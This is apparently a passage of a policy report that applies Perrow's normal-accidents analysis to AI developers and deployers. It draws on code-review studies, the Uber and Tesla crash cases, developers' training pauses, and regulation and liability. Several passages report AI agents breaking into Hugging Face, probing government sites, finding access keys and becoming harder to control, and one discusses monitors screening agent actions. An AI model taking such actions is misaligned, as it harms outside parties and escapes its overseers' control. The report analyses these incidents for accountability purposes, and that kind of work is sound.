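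Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If they have reason to think that the system poses a risk even when they use it as instructed, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. The article therefore explicitly requires knowledge and the power to stop the system, but not enough time to check it, unless a regulator reads "support" to include time.

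These Article 26 duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Most office work and programming will remain outside the high-risk rules even after those dates.

### Whether people can check the output

Software companies record who reviewed each change to their code, so code review is one of the few kinds of checking that researchers can measure. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer, in June 2025, gave engineers 12 months to double the number of pull requests they merged. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can examine before it becomes part of the program. The company did not limit staff spending on AI coding tools.

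The researchers had records of 802 programmers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each programmer's monthly output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. This removes influences that affected everyone, including the target itself. It cannot rule out every other explanation, because programmers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

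The 564 programmers who were active for at least three months reached 2.09 times their earlier output. He and colleagues' main estimate of AI's effect is lower, at 1.46 times. Review changed as follows:

| Measure | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active programmer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
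| Pull requests that people approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. Because the total grew, the percentages understate the rise in unreviewed pull requests. For every 100 pull requests at the start, 11 had no human review. By the end there were 310, and about 99 had none, a ninefold increase. The number with a written comment also rose, from 39 to about 65, so reviewers had not become lazy. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved twice as many without comment.

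Little may have been lost. The share of changes that programmers later reversed did not rise, and they were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. The automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or much of the human review may never have been necessary. He and colleagues see evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that their measures miss hidden defects and code that becomes hard to maintain. In Reason's terms, they could measure active failures that somebody noticed quickly, but not latent ones.

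The company was still an operator. It set the target, let automated reviewers take over and, late in the study, began approving some changes automatically. A reviewer whose load had doubled was less of an operator than before. If a defect in one of those automatically approved changes later harms a customer, the record will include the reviewer's name but not the target.

Evidence from open-source software is less consistent. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations with AI projects. Someone other than the change's author reviewed about 80 percent of the changes that showed no sign of AI. The rate for AI-written changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted changes by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it. The rate fell below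 30 percent among contributors whom the paper calls "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once. Their rate was already only about 50 percent in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so some of them had long worked with little review.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes made by a person working with AI were closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little responsibility for the code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members. A careful operator would want the opposite, since newcomers are less likely to spot an AI tool's mistakes.

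People cannot check every AI-written change, but they can evidently still check individual ones, and they seem to take those reviews seriously. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8 percent more rounds for AI-generated code. A study by He and colleagues found no extra rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to approval.

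AI can help reviewers, but it may not solve the problem of having too much code to review. In the survey behind *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 percent of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their reviews. The results did not support the idea that AI review removes the difficulty of handling so much AI-written code. But the survey found only correlations, and interviews suggested that people may adopt AI review because they already have too much to read.

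Programmers are also better placed than most users to catch and correct an AI's mistakes, because they are specialists, can run automated tests, and can usually undo a bad change. A clerk who checks an agent's payments has fewer tools, and the money may be gone before anyone notices an error.

### The moral crumple zone

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how people who supervise automation without fully controlling it can take the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it. She calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside.

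Kroll and colleagues cite her analysis of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Regulators certify both autopilots and pilots, but no certificate covered how the two would interact. The autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way its certification recognised, so officially only the pilots could have failed. Kroll and colleagues also draw on a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge to argue that people make poor back-ups for automation, because those who only watch a machine become complacent and lose track of what is happening.

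An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Uber developed the automated driving system, ran the test and employed the safety driver, whose job was to take over if the system failed. Uber was therefore both manufacturer and operator, and the driver was an operator in Perrow's narrower sense.

The NTSB's 2019 report found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had designed the system to leave emergency braking to the driver, who was looking at her phone. The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of drivers among the contributing factors. Uber had earlier removed the second employee from its test cars, and its managers could check how drivers behaved but rarely did.

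A prosecutor concluded in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber as a company. Only the driver was charged, with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

The driver could brake the car, and she would probably have had time if she had been watching the road. She was a real operator who failed at her job, so this is a weaker example of a moral crumple zone than Kroll and colleagues suggest. But Uber had given one person a monotonous task that people are known to do badly, then failed to check whether she was doing it. The concept explains who was punished better than it explains what caused the death.

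How Uber's other safety drivers behaved would help settle the question. If most of them also looked away for long periods, the job itself was at fault, and another driver could easily have been in the same position. If she was an exception, more of the blame belongs to her. Perrow complained that investigators seldom make this comparison, and Uber could have made it before the crash by reviewing its own recordings.

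### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot could steer within a lane and control the car's speed, but the driver had to supervise it constantly. McGee pressed the accelerator, which overrode a limit of 45 miles per hour, and was travelling at 62 when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people standing nearby, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

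The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out facts that the two sides mostly accepted before trial, many of which count against McGee. He understood that the car was not self-driving and that it was his job to react to stop signs. He would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet, about 11 seconds away at his speed. The plaintiffs' own experts conceded that he might have crashed even without Autopilot.

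Other facts count against Tesla. The car detected the stop sign, the parked Chevrolet, a pedestrian and the end of the road, but it neither sounded an alert nor braked. In three months McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention. After a strikeout, he often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and turned Autopilot on again. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his access. According to the owner's manual, Autosteer, the steering function, was only for highways and limited-access roads, but he was still able to use it on a two-lane country road.

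McGee met most of the conditions for being a real operator. He had time and could have stopped the car. His knowledge was less complete, since he testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. Tesla was the manufacturer, but it could also record how a particular driver behaved and restrict what he could do, as an airline normally can with its pilots. An airline with 23 such records about one pilot would be expected to act on them.

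On 1 August 2025 the jury assigned 33 percent of the fault to Tesla and 67 percent to McGee. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* breaks down the award against Tesla as $19.5 million for the estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. The first two sums are Tesla's share of the compensation, which implies total losses of about $129 million. According to Fortune (2025), McGee had settled separately with both plaintiffs, and Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million. Tesla received a very large penalty despite its smaller share of the fault because punitive damages are meant to punish and deter.

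Tesla (2025) asked the court to overturn the verdict, arguing that McGee was the sole cause of the injuries. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused, holding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, as Insurance Journal (2026) reports. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) defends Tesla. The plaintiffs had argued that the car should have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads, monitored the driver with a camera and braked for obstacles outside its lane. The brief replies that these features were not standard in 2019 and that no car of the time would have prevented the crash. It adds that braking for obstacles outside the lane could have made cars stop for nonexistent hazards, and other cars might then have hit them from behind. It also argues that manufacturers may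 decide to add no safety features if adding one makes them liable for omitting others.

The brief makes a strong point about braking but is less persuasive about unsuitable roads. Tesla's manual specified where drivers should use Autosteer. The 45 mph limit that McGee overrode applied only off highways and limited-access roads, so the car could already distinguish between types of road. Tesla apparently had much of what it needed to enforce its own instruction, but chose to rely on the driver.

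The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also support Tesla. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that they want the verdict thrown out or, failing that, the punitive damages cut to three times the compensatory damages. If the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensation, as Tesla argues it should, punitive damages would be limited to about $128 million. The plaintiffs answer that the jury heard enough evidence to conclude that McGee had been misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November 2026, Tesla was still asking the court to vacate the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

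Even if the verdict survives, 33 percent is one jury's judgement about one crash. Before the trial, Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* suggested that a jury might be more willing to blame designers when companies market a system as "autonomous", so a jury might assign a smaller share of the fault to a manufacturer that advertised more modestly. Benavides still shows that a court can divide fault between a manufacturer and a driver, whereas the driver was the only defendant in the Uber prosecution.

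### Who should be responsible downstream

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's risks arise mainly from deployment rather than development. If they are right, a developer cannot make a model safe for every purpose in advance. A model that writes persuasive emails has no information about whether they are advertisements or part of a fraud. The people who deploy it know the purpose, can test it under real conditions and can decide how quickly to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor also observe that organisations tend to adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous, partly because of regulation.

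The study of code review gives this position some support. The company that supplied the AI tools did not set the target of doubling output. Only the deployer could have slowed the work, hired more reviewers, or decided which changes a person had to read.

Kroll and colleagues object that designers often pass hard decisions to operators and users, then blame bad outcomes on misuse. In their example, a medical chatbot recommends drugs that should not be taken together. The nurse who has to check its advice gets the blame for missing the error, although the tool may hide the information she needs. They compare this with early factories, whose owners and machine designers blamed injuries on careless workers. Safety improved when designers built machines that workers could not run without first taking the necessary precaution. By that standard, a lockout that a driver can cancel by shifting into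 Park and back is a poor safeguard.

The two sides partly disagree because they have different people in mind. Narayanan and Kapoor are mostly concerned with organisations that can choose whether and how to use AI, and Kroll and colleagues with individuals who have to use what they are given. One can hold a hospital responsible for buying a chatbot without a trial and still think it unfair to blame the nurse who has to use it. The two sides disagree more seriously about developers. Kroll and colleagues want designers to remove hazards wherever possible, while Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that designers can foresee enough of them.

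Accident records could show whether the accidents involving a particular model stem mainly from the model or from the companies deploying it. Suppose a hundred companies use the same version for similar work. If the careful ones have few accidents and the careless ones have many, deployers control the risk and should bear most of the responsibility. If the same failure appears at nearly all of them, the fault is probably in the model, and one correction by the developer would do more good than new review procedures at every company. A developer that hosts the model is well placed to make this comparison, but it would need its customers to report what happened after they received the output.

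Deployers could also test their own staff by planting known errors in an agent's work. If reviewers catch most of the errors at the normal pace, it is reasonable to treat the reviewers as operators. If they catch most errors when work is slow but few when it is busy, whoever sets the pace is responsible. If they miss the errors even when work is slow, requiring human review does little except provide someone to blame.

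Narayanan and Kapoor's own example supports both sides. Epic, a medical software company, sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its variables was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis. The poor results appeared only when hospitals used the tool, so hospitals had to check it. But Epic had built the faulty variable into the design, and doctors could not remove it by being more vigilant.

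## Assigning each error-inducing feature to a role

Perrow's eight features of shipping describe the conditions in which operators work, so an assessor must decide who the operators are before applying them to AI. On the manufacturer reading, the developer is a manufacturer, like Boeing, and the businesses that deploy its models are the operators. On the operator reading, the developer is the operator because it runs the models. On the dual reading, the developer is both manufacturer and operator, and its customers operate their own part of the system. Perrow made none of these assignments, which are inferences from his account of shipping and air transport. The evidence for them goes up to early December 2026.

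Choosing who counts as the operator does not excuse anyone. If deployers are the operators, a developer's haste still matters, but as a cause of defects in the systems deployers receive.

### Production pressure

On the operator reading, the pressure on a frontier developer comes mainly from its rivals. Anthropic filed its S-1, the prospectus for its stock market flotation, in October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals unless its models help to build their successors. He puts the company's commitments to pay for computing power at roughly $800 billion. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that revenue depends largely on how much customers use the models, while many infrastructure costs are fixed. A developer that slows down therefore keeps paying for much of its equipment, as a shipowner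 does while a tanker waits for the tide.

Developers had promised to stop in some circumstances anyway. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found conditions for halting development in eight of twelve companies' policies, including Anthropic's. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Pausing puts a developer at the greatest disadvantage in a close race, which is also when staff are most tempted to cut corners, so the new policy no longer requires a pause when a firm rule would be most useful.

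Yet both leading companies stopped some work later in the year. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). In September it paused for the second time in three months because its agents had behaved unexpectedly on American government websites, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* adds that OpenAI expected to need more pauses as new problems appeared. That month OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its flagship model. Astra had done worse in safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026).

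Anthropic's delay is better evidence of restraint because no incident prompted it. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes his view that six weeks is "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be almost half of a three-month lead.

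Sales continued during these pauses. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than two months after shelving its predecessor, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Anthropic released two new models on 9 November. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company also kept smaller research runs going. A critical blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule or can check the new one. The post still concludes that something changed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

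The pauses show that developers can slow down, particularly after a scare, but the pressure to keep going may still be strong. Executives who are also responsible for revenue made each decision to pause, without a rule specifying when to stop. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one, while Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors.

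Developers and their supporters also cite foreign competition. According to a 1985 review of *Normal Accidents* in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law*, Perrow answered this argument in the case of genetic engineering. Investors could argue that American firms would beat Japan only under looser safety standards. He replied that the public would get the same benefits whichever country's firms sold the products. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Perrow's reply is much weaker against that position because it treats the product as something people buy rather than a source of military or political power.

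One developer cannot remove this pressure alone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on a ceiling for their models' capabilities until they can monitor the models better, but no such agreement exists. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues for a pause as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China. He expects making superintelligent AI safe to take many years, far longer than America's lead.

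On the manufacturer reading, most of this pressure counts as the manufacturer's, and the operators' pressure comes from their own managers. The software company that He and colleagues studied set its own target of doubling the number of pull requests, and its managers could have relaxed that target without an agreement among their rivals. The dual reading includes both pressures, and the developer's haste can leave customers with an undiscovered defect or little warning of a change.

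### Authority to stop

Junior officers on a ship hesitate to challenge the master, whereas OpenAI's on-call staff could recommend stopping a test but did not see how serious the situation was. The company has since made pausing the default for the most severe alerts. Nobody outside OpenAI yet knows how often staff will use the new rule.

Exame reports that more than two dozen people with knowledge of discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic spoke to Axios about unreleased models, and that employees said some of these models were becoming harder to control. This suggests that staff are less deferential than a ship's officers. But people sometimes talk to reporters because their managers haven't listened, so the interviews are weak evidence that objections change decisions inside the companies.

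If deployers are the operators, authority is mixed because a bank can withdraw an agent, but its clerk has to keep using the agent unless the bank withdraws it. Authority is also mixed on the dual reading, because the bank and the developer can each stop part of the process, but a clerk who finds a fault has no authority over the model that caused it.

### Regulation and outside checks

A shipowner can choose a lenient regulator by choosing where to register a ship. AI developers have less freedom, because European and Californian law apply to companies that do business there, wherever they train their models. But developers have influenced how strict the rules are. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order providing for a federal review of powerful models before release. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), a draft allowed 90 days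 for the review, but the signed order allows only 30, after industry objected.

Outside audits of developers are still largely voluntary. In September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its text. Each company undertakes to

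- monitor its models during training and deployment, and ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways";
- give an internal team the job of checking these controls;
- have an external auditor or evaluator assess them;
- have an independent committee of its board oversee the work.

The accord covers both of a developer's roles, since it applies to training as well as deployment. Its weakness is enforcement. Mascellino (*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and Basu (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026) summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it names no common auditor or testing method. Shipowners similarly choose and pay the classification societies that survey their ships, which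 gives the surveyors a reason to keep their clients happy. A law that requires audits, like the one in Illinois, at least prevents a company from dropping them when they become inconvenient.

Even official inspectors can miss a great deal. Perrow writes in *Accidents, Normal* that American safety inspectors declared a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia very safe shortly before an accident there. Afterwards they called it "an accident waiting to happen" and fined the company. An auditor's approval of an AI developer is worth more if the auditor has previously found faults that the company then had to correct.

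The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, can investigate AI developers without their consent. In September one of its officials confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC can demand documents that a private evaluator might never see. But an investigation of past conduct is no substitute for a requirement like the operating certificate that an airline must hold before it can fly.

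Nobody issues such a certificate to a developer that runs thousands of agents internally. Most AI law treats the developer as a manufacturer, so the regulatory gap is widest when the developer is viewed as an operator. Amodei's proposals would narrow that gap. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that he wants mandatory risk assessments before internal use and a public authority with the power to stop such use. He would also let states make stricter rules than Congress does.

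Under the manufacturer reading, regulation is patchy. A bank that buys an AI agent is still supervised by its banking regulator, but the EU's duties for deployers are delayed and don't cover most office work. Under the dual reading, there is also a risk that one regulator supervises the model and another its use, and that neither examines the two together.

### Liability and investigations

Deployers have already had to pay for their AI systems' mistakes. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The airline was liable, but for less than a thousand Canadian dollars, which gave it little financial reason to change.

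A developer's liability for harming outsiders depends largely on what a court considers reasonable care. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case in which the court found a breach of the duty of care because a tugboat lacked a working radio receiver, although tugs commonly did without one. A developer therefore can't defend a badly isolated test simply by showing that its rivals ran tests the same way. Voluntary standards can also influence what courts consider reasonable, so the White House accord might have some legal force in a lawsuit even though the government cannot enforce it.

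The law could also move costs back to the public. Kierans and colleagues describe the American cap on nuclear operators' liability, which ensures quick compensation but leaves damage above the cap uncovered. They think a similar arrangement could persuade AI developers to accept certification. Perrow would probably see the uncovered damage as another socialization of risk. Amodei wants to keep existing civil liability, so that a company that followed every AI rule would still pay for harm caused by its negligence.

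On the operator reading, investigations of developers remain a weakness. METR needed OpenAI's invitation to examine the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic agreed in October to regular evaluation by METR, but this also depends on the company's consent. On the manufacturer reading, a deployer can sometimes recover its losses from the developer if it can prove a defect, but it needs the developer's records to do so. On the dual reading, a court may have to divide the fault, as the jury did between Tesla and the driver.

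### The victims

The 1985 review of *Normal Accidents* quotes Perrow's opinion that air transport is "uniquely favored to support safety efforts" because its profits depend on safety. Many of a deployer's victims have the same influence as airline passengers. For example, a bank's customers know which bank lost their money and can move to another. Bystanders such as Naibel Benavides Leon did not have that choice.

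When a developer runs its own agents, the people hurt so far have mostly been outsiders. They included Hugging Face and some of its users. In the incidents that led to OpenAI's September pause, agents found digital keys to data at the Department of Education but collected only public information. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warns investors its models could gain access to other parties' systems. Few of the developers' own customers would have noticed these incidents without news coverage.

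These outsiders are better placed than the anonymous victims of an oil spill. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and called in law enforcement, and a government department can demand an explanation. But a small business with no security staff might never find out that an agent had copied its files.

Pilots also made aviation safer through their union. Amodei describes a similar influence at AI companies. When someone joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the effect but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to fit in. Researchers who are hard to replace have bargaining power, but they lack the motive pilots have from being aboard the planes they fly.

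### Safety equipment, reporting and blame

Perrow thought that new equipment at sea had "simply raised production pressures". Automated code reviewers may have had a similar effect on deployers. At the company that He and colleagues studied, use of the reviewers spread while output more than tripled. If programmers there reversed the same share of changes as before, the number of reversals also more than tripled. But this is only one company, and its managers had set the output target for reasons unrelated to the reviewers.

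On the operator reading, the monitoring system is the equipment to examine. Anthropic's monitor screens every action, which may let a limited staff supervise 30,000 agents. If the company added agents every time monitoring improved, the risk from each agent could fall while the total risk stayed the same. Testing this would require the number of agents per supervisor before and after each improvement, which nobody has published. On the dual reading, both effects can occur together, since a developer may sell its customers the automated reviewers that encourage them to produce more code.

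Reporting requirements are stronger for developers than for deployers. California's 2025 law gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. The definition covers deaths and injuries from a loss of control, harm from catastrophic risks, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so the law probably didn't require a report, and the warnings in May and June were even further from the definition. European law also requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, but that term also mainly means actual harm. Unlike NASA's aviation scheme, neither law collects reports of harmless mistakes.

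OpenAI's voluntary reports partly fill the gap, and they make it more forthcoming than the chemical companies Perrow tried to study. In *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999*, he recalls that companies did not want to "wash our dirty linen in public", and he eventually got into a refinery by joining a group of engineering students. Deployers rarely report AI failures to outsiders other than the developer or their own sector's regulator. On the dual reading, developers and customers have to report to each other, because customers see the damage and developers see how widespread the fault is.

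Blame falls most heavily on the people who use or operate the system. Terms of use make customers responsible for checking output, and Uber's safety driver was the only person prosecutors charged. Perrow quotes a chemical engineer who wrote that a plant needing "superhuman operators" needed modification. A payment system also needs modification if it relies on a clerk to catch one false entry among thousands.

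OpenAI did not publicly blame its on-call staff for the break-in. Calling the agents "rogue" might still serve the same purpose as blaming a crew, if it discouraged people from asking who had given them impossible tasks. Blame is easiest to shift under the dual reading, because the developer can cite misuse and the customer can cite a defective model.

The table shows where each feature belongs.

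| Feature | Manufacturer reading: deployers are the operators | Operator reading: developer is the operator | Dual reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Deployer's own output targets | Developer's race with rivals and its fixed costs | Both, with the developer's haste passed on as defects or short notice |
| Authority to stop | Deployer's managers and the staff who use the agent | Developer's on-call staff and executives | Each can stop only its own part |
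| Regulation and outside checks | Sector regulators, with AI duties still to come | Few checks on internal operation | Separate supervisors for the model and its use |
| Liability and investigations | Deployer pays its customers and may sue the developer | Developer pays if outsiders can prove lack of care | Court divides the fault |
| Victims | Deployer's customers and bystanders | Mostly outside organisations and their users | All of these |
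| Safety equipment that raises output | Automated reviewers | Monitors for agents | Developer may supply the deployer's equipment |
| Reporting of near misses | Deployer, with few duties | Developer, with duties that mostly require actual harm | Reports must travel both ways |
| Blaming the crew | Clerks, drivers and other users | Developer's on-call staff | Each party can blame the other |

### A scoring example

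Scores make it easier to see how much depends on the choice of operator. Perrow gave none, so the scores below are this report's own, and others could reasonably choose different ones. A 2 means the feature is strong with little to offset it, a 1 means the evidence is mixed or thin, and a 0 means the feature is weak or absent. In the example, the deployers are businesses that use hosted agents for office work and programming, and the developers are the large American AI companies.

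| Feature | Deployers as operators | Developer as operator | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | 1: managers set targets but can relax them | 2: rivals are close, costs are fixed and pauses are discretionary | +1 |
| Authority to stop | 1: the business can stop the agent, but its staff may lack time to judge | 1: the new rules favour stopping but are untested | 0 |
| Regulation and outside checks | 1: sector regulators exist, but most AI duties are absent or delayed | 2: nobody licenses internal operation, and most audits are voluntary | +1 |
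| Liability and investigations | 1: customers can sue, but few failures get an independent investigation | 2: outsiders bear the harm, and accident investigators need an invitation | +1 |
| Victims | 1: customers can leave, but bystanders cannot | 1: outsiders are hurt, but many can complain effectively | 0 |
| Safety equipment that raises output | 1: one company's record suggests it | 1: plausible, but nobody has measured it | 0 |
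| Reporting of near misses | 2: few duties and no common scheme | 1: some duties and some voluntary reports | −1 |
| Blaming the crew | 2: contracts and prosecutors single out the person checking | 0: the public account did not blame on-call staff | −2 |
| **Total out of 16** | **10** | **10** | **0** |

Five of the eight scores change when the developer is treated as the operator, and the totals are equal only by coincidence. Pressure, regulation and liability look worse, while reporting and blame look better. The score for victims stays at 1 even though the victims are different people, so the same score can reflect different facts.

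Small changes to the method break the tie.

| Calculation | Deployers as operators | Developer as operator | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features count equally | 10 | 10 | 16 |
| Blaming the crew removed | 8 | 10 | 14 |
| Production pressure removed | 9 | 8 | 14 |
| Production pressure and liability count double | 12 | 14 | 20 |
| Reporting counts double | 12 | 11 | 18 |

Each of these choices is defensible. One reason to remove blame is that it overlaps with investigations. Perrow's *Accidents, Normal* supports giving extra weight to production pressure and liability, because it attributes preventable accidents to production pressures, investigations by interested parties and the socialization of risk. Researchers who study unusually reliable organisations stress learning from experience, so they might double the weight of reporting instead.

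A reader who gives more weight to the pauses could also lower the developer's score for production pressure to 1, which would put the developer at 9 and the deployers at 10. A difference of one or two points therefore can't show which group is more accident-prone. The individual scores are more useful because they show what to fix. A regulator using these scores would start with reporting and blame among deployers, and with production pressure, regulation and liability among developers.

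On the dual reading, an assessor should keep both columns and give a total for each, because adding the totals would mean treating a bank's staff as though they worked for the developer.

### Common mistakes

It is easy to count one pressure twice. If a developer releases a model early because a competitor is about to release one, and a bank then has too little time to test it, the bank's rush has the same cause as the developer's. To check whether the bank also has its own pressure, one can ask whether its staff would still rush if the developer had no competitors. Staff at the company in the code-review study would have, because the company's own managers had set the target.

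The same evidence of restraint can also appear twice. Anthropic's October prospectus mentioned a delay to pretraining of "more than a month", and its November essay announced a delay of at least six weeks. Tech Trenches treats these as one delay described to two audiences, which seems right, but someone who collected headlines could have counted two.

An assessment can miss a feature if manufacturers and operators each assign it to the other. The sociologist Lee Clarke studied the response to dioxin contamination in an office building in Binghamton, New York. The initial accident was a simple component failure, but the organisations involved fought over its cause, who was responsible and who controlled the clean-up. Perrow concluded that a group of organisations can have a system accident, just as a single organisation can.

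Checks on AI customers could fall into such a gap. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that customer verification varies with the channel people use to reach its models, according to NDTV Profit. If a developer leaves the checks to a cloud company, and the cloud company assumes the developer's safeguards will catch dangerous users, nobody examines the customer properly. An assessor should name one party for each task, or record that nobody does it.

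An AI developer may really be both a manufacturer and an operator, but people on both sides of an argument also switch between the two comparisons, which lets them choose whichever suits their case. Someone defending a developer might compare it with Boeing when a customer misuses a model, since Boeing does not fly the airliners, but with an airline when praising how quickly it can withdraw a faulty model. A critic can judge the developer as an airline when its agents escape and as Boeing when its product has a defect.

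In the example, either reading gives 10 out of 16 if the assessor applies it to every feature. An assessor who switches between the readings could get a score as low as 7, by taking the lower score for each feature, or as high as 13, by taking the higher. Assessors can avoid this distortion by deciding which organisation corresponds to the airline, and for which system, before looking at the evidence on any feature.

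## Testing the result with a method that names no single operator

Many safety engineers would object to choosing between the developer and the deployer, because naming any single operator draws attention to one part of the system and away from the rest. In their view, accidents happen when people and machines fail to control a dangerous process adequately, and legislators, regulators, companies and equipment all share the work of controlling it.

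When a British ferry capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, different people had made the decisions about the ship's design, the harbour's design, cargo and passenger handling, the timetable and the running of the vessel. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues use an analysis by the engineer Jens Rasmussen to argue that these people did not know how their decisions would interact. Each decision may have been reasonable on its own. An assessor who began by deciding whether the captain or the shipowner was the operator might never have looked at the harbour.

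### Leveson's criticism of Perrow

Nancy Leveson and her colleagues agree with Perrow that complexity and tight coupling make accidents more likely. But they don't think either is a fixed property of an industry, because engineers choose how complex and tightly coupled to make a design. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling by dividing the sky into sectors, limiting handovers between sectors, and keeping aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct their mistakes. Perrow agrees about this example, and in *Normal Accidents* he describes air traffic control as a system that people had made less tightly coupled. He and Leveson's group disagree about how often the same can be done elsewhere.

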